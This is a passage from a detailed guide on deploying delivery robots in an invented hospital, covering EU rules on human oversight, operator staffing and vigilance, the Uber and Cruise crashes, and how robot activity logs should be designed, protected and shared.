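Staff who steer robots remotely with a joystick are drivers under the Regulation, which requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The contract should state whether the supplier's remote staff only supervise or also drive.

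These rules require the function to be active but don't require anyone to sit at the screen, so a console in an empty room might meet them. The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the people who supervise. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

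For machinery, only the manufacturer's duty is due to return after the amendment of July 2026, because the requirements that the Commission must move into the Machinery Regulation include Article 14 but not Article 26. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, Parliament or the Council can still block the Commission's act by objecting within two months, extendable to four. If the act passes, a manufacturer will have to build a robot that a competent person can oversee, but the hospital's duty to provide that person will still come from employment law.

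### How many robots can one person look after?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. They build it up from two quantities:

1. The neglect time *N* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention.
2. The interaction time *I* is how long a person needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of interaction effort, because thinking takes up more of it than pressing buttons.
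3. Each robot therefore needs a share *I*/(*I* + *N*) of one person's time.
4. The fan-out is the inverse of that share, (*I* + *N*)/*I*, which equals *N*/*I* + 1.

Suppose each hospital robot calls for help once every 120 minutes of running, and each call takes 4 minutes. Each robot then needs 3.2% of an operator's time, and the fan-out is 120/4 + 1 = 31.

Thirty-one robots per operator is far too optimistic as a staffing level, because at 3.2% each they fill the operator's time completely. That works only if each robot calls just as the operator finishes with the last one, and real calls arrive irregularly. With six robots, a robot that calls has about a 16% chance of finding the operator busy, because each of the other five has a 3.2% chance of already being helped or waiting for help. The table gives results for other cases, assuming that calls come at random, that their length varies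 randomly around the average, and that one person answers them in order.

| Robots | Minutes between calls | Minutes per call | Fan-out by the formula | Calls that find the operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 4 | 31 | 16% | 0.7 min |
| 6 | 60 | 4 | 16 | 31% | 1.6 min |
| 6 | 120 | 9 | 14 | 34% | 4.1 min |
| 12 | 120 | 4 | 31 | 35% | 2.0 min |
| 31 | 120 | 4 | 31 | 87% | 16 min |

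The third row is the most worrying. If the site supervisor has to walk to the robot and this adds five minutes, a third of callers have to wait even with six robots. With a second trained person, both would be busy for only about 1% of calls in the first row, which is the best argument for paying for the deputy.

Even these figures assume that robots get stuck independently, and often they don't. A failed lift, a fire alarm or a network fault stops the whole fleet, as happened to Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut. If all six hospital robots call at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for help with one person responding and 8 minutes with two. The supervisor should then prioritise the robots by location, so that one in a fire doorway comes before one in a waiting bay, whichever called first.

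Olsen and Goodrich name further limits. A person can remember the state of only so many robots, so each interaction takes longer as the number grows. Robots can get in each other's way, and adding more then achieves nothing. Neglect time can increase without the robots doing more work. Halving the hospital robots' speed would lengthen the time before they next got stuck, but they would not deliver more linen. If an engineer has to remap the building every month to keep the robots running, that work also counts as interaction, although it never appears in the operator's call list.

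Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its version of the formula on activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. This choice matters on the dementia ward, where a robot might be able to run for two hours without help, but a nurse would still want to check it more often. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. Goodrich is one of its authors, so the criticism comes partly from the original team.

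In experiments, the practical limit is well below what a simple division suggests. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people steer 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots through a search for disaster victims. Performance was better with 8 robots than with 4 or 12, while the participants' workload rose with each increase. These operators planned the robots' paths and moved their cameras, which is much more work than answering a delivery robot's call.

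One person can supervise more robots when the robots are more autonomous. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams and colleagues studied a commander in a US military field exercise who directed about 100 ground and air robots by giving orders to groups of them. The commander completed the missions, but the workload estimates often crossed the threshold for overload. The study covered one highly trained person on a training site without patients.

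Cruise's commercial fleet of driverless taxis gives a more useful comparison. In November 2023, when General Motors owned most of the company, Cruise's chief executive wrote that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4% of the time. By the formula, one person could look after 25 to 50 cars. Cruise told CNBC that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20. It therefore left at least a fifth of the theoretical capacity unused, despite a strong incentive to keep staff numbers low.

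The invented hospital should therefore time real calls during its trial, including the walk to the robot, and base staffing on how long a robot can safely wait for help. Fan-out is useful for comparing two suppliers' robots on the same route, but it is a poor guide to staffing the night shift.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The queue calculation assumes that the operator responds properly to each call. That is harder when nearly all the calls are trivial, and harder still when the operator must watch a screen for problems that trigger no alarm.

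During the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured for the Royal Air Force how well people keep watch for rare signals. In the experiment described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

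People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People also tend to stop checking reliable machines. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a flight simulation with several tasks, one of which a computer handled and sometimes got wrong. Volunteers noticed about 33% of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability varied between high and low. The effect disappeared when watching the computer was their only task, but a site supervisor in a hospital will nearly always have other tasks.

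The six hospital robots each run 6,000 hours a year and call the supervisor once every two hours, which adds up to 18,000 calls a year. If one call a month is a real emergency, such as a patient trapped against a wall, the supervisor answers about 1,500 calls for each emergency. Most of the others will be about a trolley in the way. The supervisor is unlikely to look carefully at the picture every time before pressing "continue".

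Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the problem, since the person watching cares more about a patient than about a double step on a dial. But in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She also argued that as a machine improves, its operator intervenes less often and loses practice, and the cases that still need intervention are the difficult ones. This applies directly to delivery robots.

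For the hospital, several measures follow from this:

- Nobody has to watch the live map continuously. The robots raise the alarm, and the plan does not count on the supervisor to notice anything the robots have missed.
- Alarms come in two kinds with different sounds. "Path blocked" can wait, while "contact" or "person on the floor" cannot, and for those the software offers no "continue" button until someone has gone to look.
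- The maintainer inserts test calls, as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. A test call a week would give each supervisor some practice and the owner a measured response time.
- When a robot calls ten times a week about the same trolley, somebody moves the trolley.

The last of these is probably the most effective, because it shortens the queue and makes the remaining calls worth attention.

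### Taking over

A handover fails if the person needs more time than the situation allows. Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 s on average, with study averages from 0.7 to almost 20 s. In most of these studies, the drivers had to react to something urgent. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator, who could take over when they felt ready, took between about 2 and 26 s.

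Even the average response is too slow to prevent a collision on the ward. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s that relied on a person who needed 2.7 s to respond would travel 3.2 m before it began to brake and 4.0 m before it stopped. With its own scanner, it stops in 1.32 m. A remote operator would be slower still, because of the network delay and because they are not holding a steering wheel. So no entry in the hospital's risk assessment may rely on a supervisor to prevent a collision. This is consistent with the Machinery Regulation, which requires the robot to perform its own safety functions.

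Other handovers allow more time, and for each one the plan can compare the time available with the time the supervisor needs. If a robot fails in a fire doorway during an alarm, the door must close within seconds but the supervisor needs up to five minutes, so the nearest member of staff has to push the robot clear. Every nurse on the route therefore has to learn to use the brake release, although the table gives their role only as receiving boxes. If a robot carrying linen stops in a waiting bay, a half-hour delay does no harm.

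The content of the handover message also matters. "Robot 4 needs assistance" leaves a remote operator to work out where the robot is, what it was doing and why it stopped. A better message would be "Robot 4, dementia ward, outside room 12, carrying medicine; lost its position; the scanner detects someone 0.4 m away." To send it, the robot has to detect that something is wrong. In a talk summarised by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Michael Milford, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, argues that a slightly less accurate system that detects when it is unsure will often be far better than a more accurate one that doesn't. He adds that robotics, unlike aerospace, has made little use of such methods so far. A buyer can test whether a robot detects its own problems by covering a scanner or moving a landmark and timing how long it takes to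 call for help.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

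The system detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and lost track of where she was heading with each change, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. It predicted the collision 1.2 s before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The system gave no warning until 0.2 s before impact, a time in which a car at 39 mph covers about 3.5 m.

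The operator looked down about 6 s before the impact and looked up again about 1 s before it. The NTSB found that she had been looking towards her own phone, which was streaming a television programme, for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers later disputed that she was watching the programme. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture.

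Uber had made the operator's duty harder in several ways. Until the autumn before the crash, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to handle the data. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It also switched off the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the others. Cameras in the cabin recorded the operators, but managers seldom watched the recordings.

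Research on vigilance makes lapses of some kind predictable across hundreds of operators on repeated loops of the same road, so a company that relies on their attention has to check whether they are attentive. The Uber operator was streaming television against the company's rules, and she may have been inattentive that night under any arrangement. But even if she had been looking at the road, she could still have had very little time, because nothing told her that the software had failed to identify what it was detecting.

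Uber stopped its road tests and resumed them in Pittsburgh in December 2018. It put two people back into each car, monitored them in real time, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's braking system on. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require firms to submit a plan for managing operators' inattention before it lets them test. In December 2020, Uber announced that it was selling its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor.

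In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

### Where the blame lands

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her main cases are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. In both, she finds, accounts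 that focused on the operators' errors gave too little weight to control rooms, cockpits and training that had left people badly informed at the decisive moment.

If a box of medicine went missing in the hospital at night, the records would name the nurse who was due to receive it. They would not show that she was alone with 24 patients, or that the message had reached a tablet in a locked office. An investigator who started from her name would attribute the loss to her mistake.

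The usual reply is that without named people, nobody is responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes four ways this can happen. Nobody may be culpable, nobody may be able to explain a decision to those it affected, public bodies may have no one to hold to account, and the people who build and run a system may not feel obliged to prevent harm. The hospital has six robots, a supplier, an integrator, a fleet service and three shifts of porters, so a fault would soon occur that each party regards as another's responsibility. If the rota names a person responsible for the robots, that person will move one that is blocking a fire doorway.

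The two positions conflict less if we distinguish responsibility for a task from blame for a result. Fisher and colleagues, reporting on a seminar of philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, list role responsibility, which belongs to a specific function, separately from moral and legal responsibility. The hospital needs a named receiver with role responsibility, but that person isn't necessarily morally or legally responsible when the box disappears. The call in Social Europe to hold those who design and deploy a system accountable is similarly meant to keep blame off the workers who use it.

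Elish's argument goes too far if it is used to excuse anyone who works with an automated system. A porter who tapes over a scanner because the robot keeps stopping has done something wrong, and the hospital needs to say so for the sake of the other patients on the ward. The argument is strongest where a person had a duty without the means to perform it, and a plan can be checked for such duties before anything goes wrong. For each duty in the roles table, the accountable owner asks the person who holds it on the worst shift of the week to carry it out while somebody times them. If the night nurse cannot reach the ward door within ten minutes in three tries out of five, she does not have the means to perform the duty, and the owner has to change the rota, the delivery time or the task.

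The owner should also personally sign for the residual risk of each duty, including the number of robots per supervisor. If the hospital later adds four robots without adding a porter, the owner, rather than the porter, is then responsible for that decision.

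## What must be recorded?

The deployment record documents what the hospital knew and decided before the robots started work, including the owner's signature for each residual risk. The operating record covers what happened afterwards. It consists of the operating log, stored automatically by the robots and their control system, and staff reports on interventions, near misses and changes. If a robot hits someone at 1.2 m/s, the log shows the speed, and the deployment record shows whether the hospital had approved it for that corridor.

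### The deployment record

In the invented hospital, the deployment record has six parts.

| Part | What it contains | What calls for a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Site description | Limits, measurements, who walked the route and at what hour | Building work; furniture that stays |
| Risk assessment | The grade for each task and the reason for it | A new task, load, ward or group of patients |
| Software and map | Version numbers for each robot, scanner settings, no-go areas, speed zones | Any update or new scan |
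| Roles | The holder and deputy of each role | Every shift |
| Training | Name, date, and what the person practised | New staff; a changed procedure |
| Sign-off | The owner's name, the date, and the versions of the other parts | A change in any of them |

The sign-off must list the versions of the other records. If the owner signs only "the robot plan", then a year later, when the risk assessment is in its fourth version, nobody remembers which one the owner read. The hospital therefore never overwrites an old version and only adds an end date to it. It also tracks versions separately for each robot, because an update may reach robot 1 on Monday and robot 6 on Thursday, and until then the two may follow different speed limits in the same corridor.

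The list of roles is the part of the record most likely to be wrong, because the people on duty may differ from those on the rota. The shift leader therefore confirms the names at the start of each shift and notes any swaps.

### How long the law requires logs to exist

EU law covers mainly the automatic part of the record.

| Provision | What it requires | Who has the duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
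| AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk system can record events automatically | Provider | The system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Keeping the logs under the provider's control | Provider | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Keeping the logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | At least six months |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 | The machine identifies its safety software and collects evidence of changes to software or configuration | Manufacturer | None stated |
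| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | A tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale | Manufacturer | Five years after each upload |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Data on safety-related decisions in self-evolving machines | Manufacturer | One year after collection |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page, which reproduces the Act's text, mentions only "events (logs)". RGPD's *Article 12*, a training provider's copy, adds that the events must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The Act doesn't say which data to record for these purposes. According to the aai-institute, that follows from the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

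These articles do not apply directly to the hospital's carts, but from December 2027 they would apply to fleet software that scored nurses. Even then, deployers would have to keep only the logs under their control, so a hospital whose supplier stores everything on its own servers may have no logs to keep.

Under European Union rules, the five-year machinery log and the one-year data serve only to prove to an authority that the machinery conforms, so the rules don't give the hospital's own investigator a right to read either.

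The periods are also shorter than the time an injured person has to claim. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, a person generally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. If a patient's family claims after 18 months, the manufacturer may lawfully have deleted the data on the robot's decisions. The hospital therefore has to decide for itself what to record and how long to keep it.

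### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box, because they considered it irresponsible to deploy robots among people without one. It records, with the date and time, what the robot's sensors measured, what its software decided and what its motors did. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves.

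*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what a data recorder should store for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes sampled camera images and sound, motor commands and the resulting joint positions, speech, battery level, network status and the robot's position. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event recorder may keep only 30 seconds.

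A draft specification followed in Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It has three kinds of record:

- One record describes the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives the contact details of a responsible person.
- A second describes the store itself, with the number of records and the times of the oldest and newest.
- The rest hold operating data, such as wheel positions, infrared readings, text commands, and a numbered decision with a reason like "obstacle detected".

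The draft would be a weak basis for a hospital contract. In the operating records, every field for sensors, movement and decisions is optional, so two manufacturers could both comply while keeping logs that have almost nothing in common. The 2020 list included the robot's position, but the draft has no dedicated field for it, nor for the control mode or the map version. A manufacturer can add them in a free field. The robot's version number is also optional and is stored in the single record that describes the robot, so after an update that record cannot show which version was running a month earlier.

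The suggested recording intervals are also too long for a moving cart. The default for motors and short-range sensors is one record every 2 s, and the hospital's robots can travel 2.4 m in that time. Camera images might be recorded every 10 s.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) is draft 0.1, written to invite comments. Winfield calls it incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. The basic design is still good, especially the one-way flow of data and the storage of each decision with its reason.

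IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines testable levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. It defines them separately for each group that needs to understand a system, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses, so a robot can score well for users and badly for investigators. A hospital can write the level it wants for investigators into the purchase contract, but it still needs a list of the fields to record.

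### A log for the hospital's robots

The entries in this table are invented.

| Field | Example | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 19:42:09.3, from a clock shared with the lifts and doors | The order of events |
| Position | 41.2 m, 7.9 m; estimated error 0.1 m | Where the robot was |
| Sensor summary | Nearest object 0.8 m ahead | Whether the robot detected the person |
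| Decision | Brake; object inside the stopping distance | Whether the software responded, and why |
| Movement | Commanded 0 m/s; measured 1.2 m/s | Whether the brakes worked |
| Control mode | Autonomous, remote, pushed by hand, or docking | Who or what chose the movement |
| Person in charge | Supervisor 17; no remote operator | Who could have intervened |
| Versions | Software 8.2; map 12 | Which limits the robot was following |
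| Counter and heartbeat | Record 5,120,446; powered up and working | Whether records are missing |

A software engineer is most likely to leave out the fields for the control mode and the person in charge. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which such logs don't capture. The argument is about workflows in general and isn't based on robot accidents, but the Tempe crash fits it well.

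The hospital's robots need to log when a person takes control from the software, even if the robot's motion doesn't change. If a remote operator takes over a robot moving at 0.5 m/s and keeps it at that speed, the speed record alone doesn't show the change of control. *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (2026) describes a controller for electrically powered surgical instruments that follows this rule. The controller labels each change by its cause (a pedal, the software or a takeover) and logs a takeover even if the output stays the same, because the surgeon has taken control from the software at that moment.

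The surgical module also shows why records need separate fields for commands and results. It logs what the controller ordered, without feedback from the instrument. In one test, using two pedals in a particular sequence caused a fault that blocked the output, so a logged request did not prove that energy reached the instrument. Likewise, a logged order to brake does not prove that the cart slowed.

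Sensor summaries are necessary because raw data take up too much space. *Boxi* (2025) describes a research sensor unit that records about 25 GB in ten minutes. At that rate, the six hospital robots would produce 5.4 million GB a year over their combined 36,000 hours. A summary of 300 bytes ten times a second comes to about 390 GB a year for the whole fleet, which fits on one ordinary disk. The robots can keep the full scanner data for a few minutes and save them only after an event such as a hard stop, a contact or a press of the emergency button.

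Logs also have gaps. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) examined 51 recordings from a four-legged robot. New data arrived at a median of about 50 times a second, but only 9 times a second in one recording, and two recordings had gaps of 10.5 s and 49.4 s. The hospital's robot could drive almost the length of a 60 m ward corridor during the longer gap. The old log format had no packet counter, so the researchers could not tell whether the network had lost the data or whether the robot or the logging computer had stalled. If the robot numbers each packet, missing numbers point to loss after that step, while unbroken numbers with a jump in time point to a stall on the robot.

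Staff have to record what a robot cannot log, such as a patient who has stopped leaving her room. They get a short near-miss form for the robot's number, the time, the place and what happened. When the supervisor restarts a robot, the software prompts for a reason. Someone also has to link each job to the robot's movements. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a dataset from working mobile robots, stores dispatch events and robot states separately. Each dispatch event has its own identifier and time and, where relevant, a job number. The dataset also keeps a raw copy of the robot states beside the cleaned one. The hospital should keep a raw copy too, because a row deleted as an obvious error may show that a scanner is failing.

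### A staged accident

In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory acted out a warehouse accident, and two others investigated it as if it were real. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the plot. Paul shelves boxes while wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame on his arms that helps him lift. He and his supervisor, Mike, quarrel and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul then keeps working without a supervisor, against his manager's advice. A box drops on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

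Only the volunteer who played Paul knew the whole plot. The others had instructions for their own parts and improvised. The investigators knew only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and interviewed six people, including a representative of the manufacturer, before reading the log.

The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six were readings from sensors on Paul's arm muscles and the decisions based on them. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of the two elbow joints. The muscle readings were missing because of a fault that day.

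The investigators could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested he had not, but they had little confidence in this without the muscle readings. They were much surer that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all values dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were right, as cutting the power was part of the plot. Among other things, they recommended a design that doesn't freeze under load when the power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

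The evidence on both accidents is weaker than the paper suggests. A push may take less than half a second, so a log with one reading per second could miss it. The zeros could mean a broken recorder just as easily as a power loss, which is why the investigators wanted a "heartbeat" record. Winfield and colleagues report this, yet they also call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence of a power loss. The investigators probably reached the right answer because the log agreed with Paul's account that the device had stopped responding.

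In the debriefing, the investigators said that the log was hard to interpret and that they wanted software to plot or replay it. They thought they should have read it before the interviews to ask better questions, but they also saw a risk in this, because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

The same project, RoboTIPS, staged an accident with a care robot in 2022 and, in 2023, an investigation of a toy robot dog whose behaviour had been changed by a software virus. The investigators found what part the robot played in the accident and why the dog misbehaved. These exercises show that investigators can use such a log, but not how much it adds, because no second team worked without it and the people who staged the exercises had also developed the recorder.

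### One collision, investigated twice

Suppose a patient on the invented hospital's dementia ward steps out of her room at 19:42 and robot 4 knocks her down. She breaks her wrist. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 19:41:12 | Path blocked by a trolley; control mode changes to remote; operator 5 |
| 19:41:31 | Operator 5 sends "continue"; control mode changes to autonomous |
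| 19:42:09.0 | 1.2 m/s; no speed zone; map 12 |
| 19:42:09.3 | Object 0.8 m ahead; decision to brake |
| 19:42:09.8 | Braking begins |
| 19:42:10.0 | Contact at 1.0 m/s |

The hospital's investigators use why-because analysis, the method that Winfield and colleagues recommend for robot accidents. They write down the events and conditions, draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, and test each arrow by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. They also include things that should have happened but did not. In the 2020 chapter's invented case, an elderly woman falls at home and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The analysis shows that her alarm bracelet would not have helped either, because it relied on the same faulty home network as the robot.

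The hospital's ward limit is 0.5 m/s. At that speed the robot would have stopped within 0.38 m, less than half the distance to the patient, so its excess speed was a cause. It was going too fast because map 12 had no speed zone on that stretch. The deployment record shows that the integrator loaded map 12 the previous afternoon after rescanning the ward, and that the owner had signed only for map 11. The remote operator had handed control back 39 s before the collision and did not set the speed. That evening, the hospital put all six robots back on map 11.

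Now suppose the log doesn't record the control mode or the map version. The investigators plot the robot's coordinates on map 11, the version in the sign-off, which has a speed zone there, so the robot seems to have exceeded its limit. The supplier's call list shows that operator 5 was dealing with robot 4 in the same minute, and nothing shows that she had handed it back. They conclude that she drove it too fast. The supplier retrains her, but the next morning all six robots pass the same doors at 1.2 m/s.

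Careful investigators might still find the truth, because the rescan shifted the map's origin by half a metre and the plotted position doesn't match where witnesses found the robot. The Machinery Regulation's rule on evidence of configuration changes might also lead them to the new map. But they would need to suspect the map first, and the operator offers a simpler explanation.

Even the complete record doesn't show why the integrator left out the speed zone or why nobody asked the owner to sign again, so the investigators have to interview people. The recording interval also matters, because only 0.7 s passed between detection and contact. With one record every 2 s, the whole collision could have fallen between two entries.

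### Who holds the log

The supplier often holds the log, since the robots send their data to its servers, and it has the most to lose if the log shows a defect. Winfield and colleagues warn that after an accident with a home robot, the family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill. In 2020 they knew of no public body in Britain that specialised in such accidents. They recommend an investigating team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on human-robot interaction, a senior manager from the site and an engineer from the manufacturer. The engineer is needed because the data are often in a format that only the manufacturer can read.

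The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product, including a firm that rents it, a right to the data that its use generates. This right covers raw data and data that has had only basic processing, if the holder can readily obtain them, so a supplier may refuse to hand over what its software inferred from them. The contract should therefore list every field in the log, including decisions and their reasons, and give the hospital its own copy each night in a documented format. The nightly copy also preserves records that the robot later overwrites. If a robot stores only the last 24 hours, its record of a near miss on Friday will be gone by the time a relative reports it on Monday.

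Whoever holds the log can also alter it. The black-box draft adds a checksum to each record, a short code computed from its contents, which detects accidental damage. It would not stop a person who changes a record and then recomputes the code. A stronger method works like this:

1. The recorder computes a cryptographic hash of each record, a code that changes unpredictably if even one character changes.
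2. It writes that hash into the next record, so altering one record breaks the link to all later ones.
3. Every hour it sends the latest hash to the hospital's records office, which has no access to the supplier's log.

A supplier that rewrote the log could recompute every hash, but the result would no longer match the one in the records office. The method doesn't protect the latest hour of the log. It also can't detect data that were wrong from the start, for example because a porter had taped over the scanner.

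### Who may read it

A good log also records what staff do, such as when each nurse opened a compartment and how quickly each supervisor answered a call. If managers use it for appraisals, staff will have a reason not to report near misses. According to Winfield and colleagues, airlines usually keep safety information out of line management and disciplinary processes for this reason. The hospital can follow them by identifying staff in the log by number and keeping the list of names in a separate file that the accountable owner and a staff representative must open together. Deliberate acts, such as theft from the medicine compartment, need a separate procedure that staff know about in advance.

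The GDPR also limits how long the hospital can keep the log, because it allows personal data to be stored only as long as the purpose requires. The data protection assessment made before deployment should set the periods. The invented hospital deletes stored camera images after three days and the full log after a year. It keeps the file on any injury or serious near miss for ten years, after which most claims under the Product Liability Directive lapse. If someone first reports a near miss after 14 months, the log from that day will already have been deleted. The hospital accepts this because the alternative is to keep several years of data on everybody's movements.

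An injured patient can ask for the data about herself. If she sues over a defect, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the Directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep logs they can produce.

### The Cruise collision

A complete log helps only if someone passes on what it contains. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

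Cruise had the video and the vehicle's data. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which the company hired to review its response, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to show officials the video and let them see the dragging for themselves. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody described the dragging to them. The law firm found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, misjudgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

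California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million because its crash reports had omitted the dragging. Cruise then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

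Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, so the firm's finding on intent deserves some caution, and Cruise later admitted to submitting a report it knew was incomplete. Whatever the intent, the failure was in reporting the event, not in recording it. The hospital's plan should state who reports an injury, to whom and by when. The first report should describe the worst thing that happened in plain words, even if a video is attached. Someone other than its author should compare it with the log before it is sent.

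### What police forces should disclose

The public needs regular information as well as reports on accidents, especially where robots can be used against people. The Policing Project proposes that police forces record and disclose at least four things each time they deploy a robot:

- how they used it for an authorised purpose
- what kind of incident it was
- which types of data they collected and which analysis they ran on them
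- how the incident ended, including any arrest or other enforcement

Police forces should give advance notice of where patrol robots will go and why, and may withhold the notice only if they document significant grounds for secrecy. The notice would show whether they send robots to some neighbourhoods and human officers to others, and whether they send robots to protests or places of worship. Human operators should decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with people, and the system should log their commands automatically. The centre also wants regulation to set how long forces may keep the data, and wants officials such as inspectors general to audit how forces use the robots.

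The four items leave out injuries, malfunctions and near misses, so a robot that knocked over a bystander on its way to a bomb threat could appear in the register only as a successful bomb disposal. A hospital has the opposite problem, because it routinely records faults and injuries but may never publish what its robots' cameras collect. Each month, the invented hospital posts a page by the ward entrance listing trips, hard stops, injuries and near misses, along with what the sensors recorded and who asked to see it.

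## What evidence is needed before the robot may start?

The accountable owner of the invented hospital has to sign before the robots start running, when the monthly figures by the ward entrance do not exist yet. The owner therefore relies on tests, calculations and the supplier's documents. Each covers part of the question, so the owner also needs to know how they fit together and where they leave gaps.

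### A safety case for one claim

A safety case connects a claim to the evidence that supports it. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which has boxes for the claims (called goals), the context in which they hold, and the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues start with the goal that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then split it into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about operation outside it. Black squares mark items that the writer must also give reasons to trust, such as the list of hazardous scenarios.

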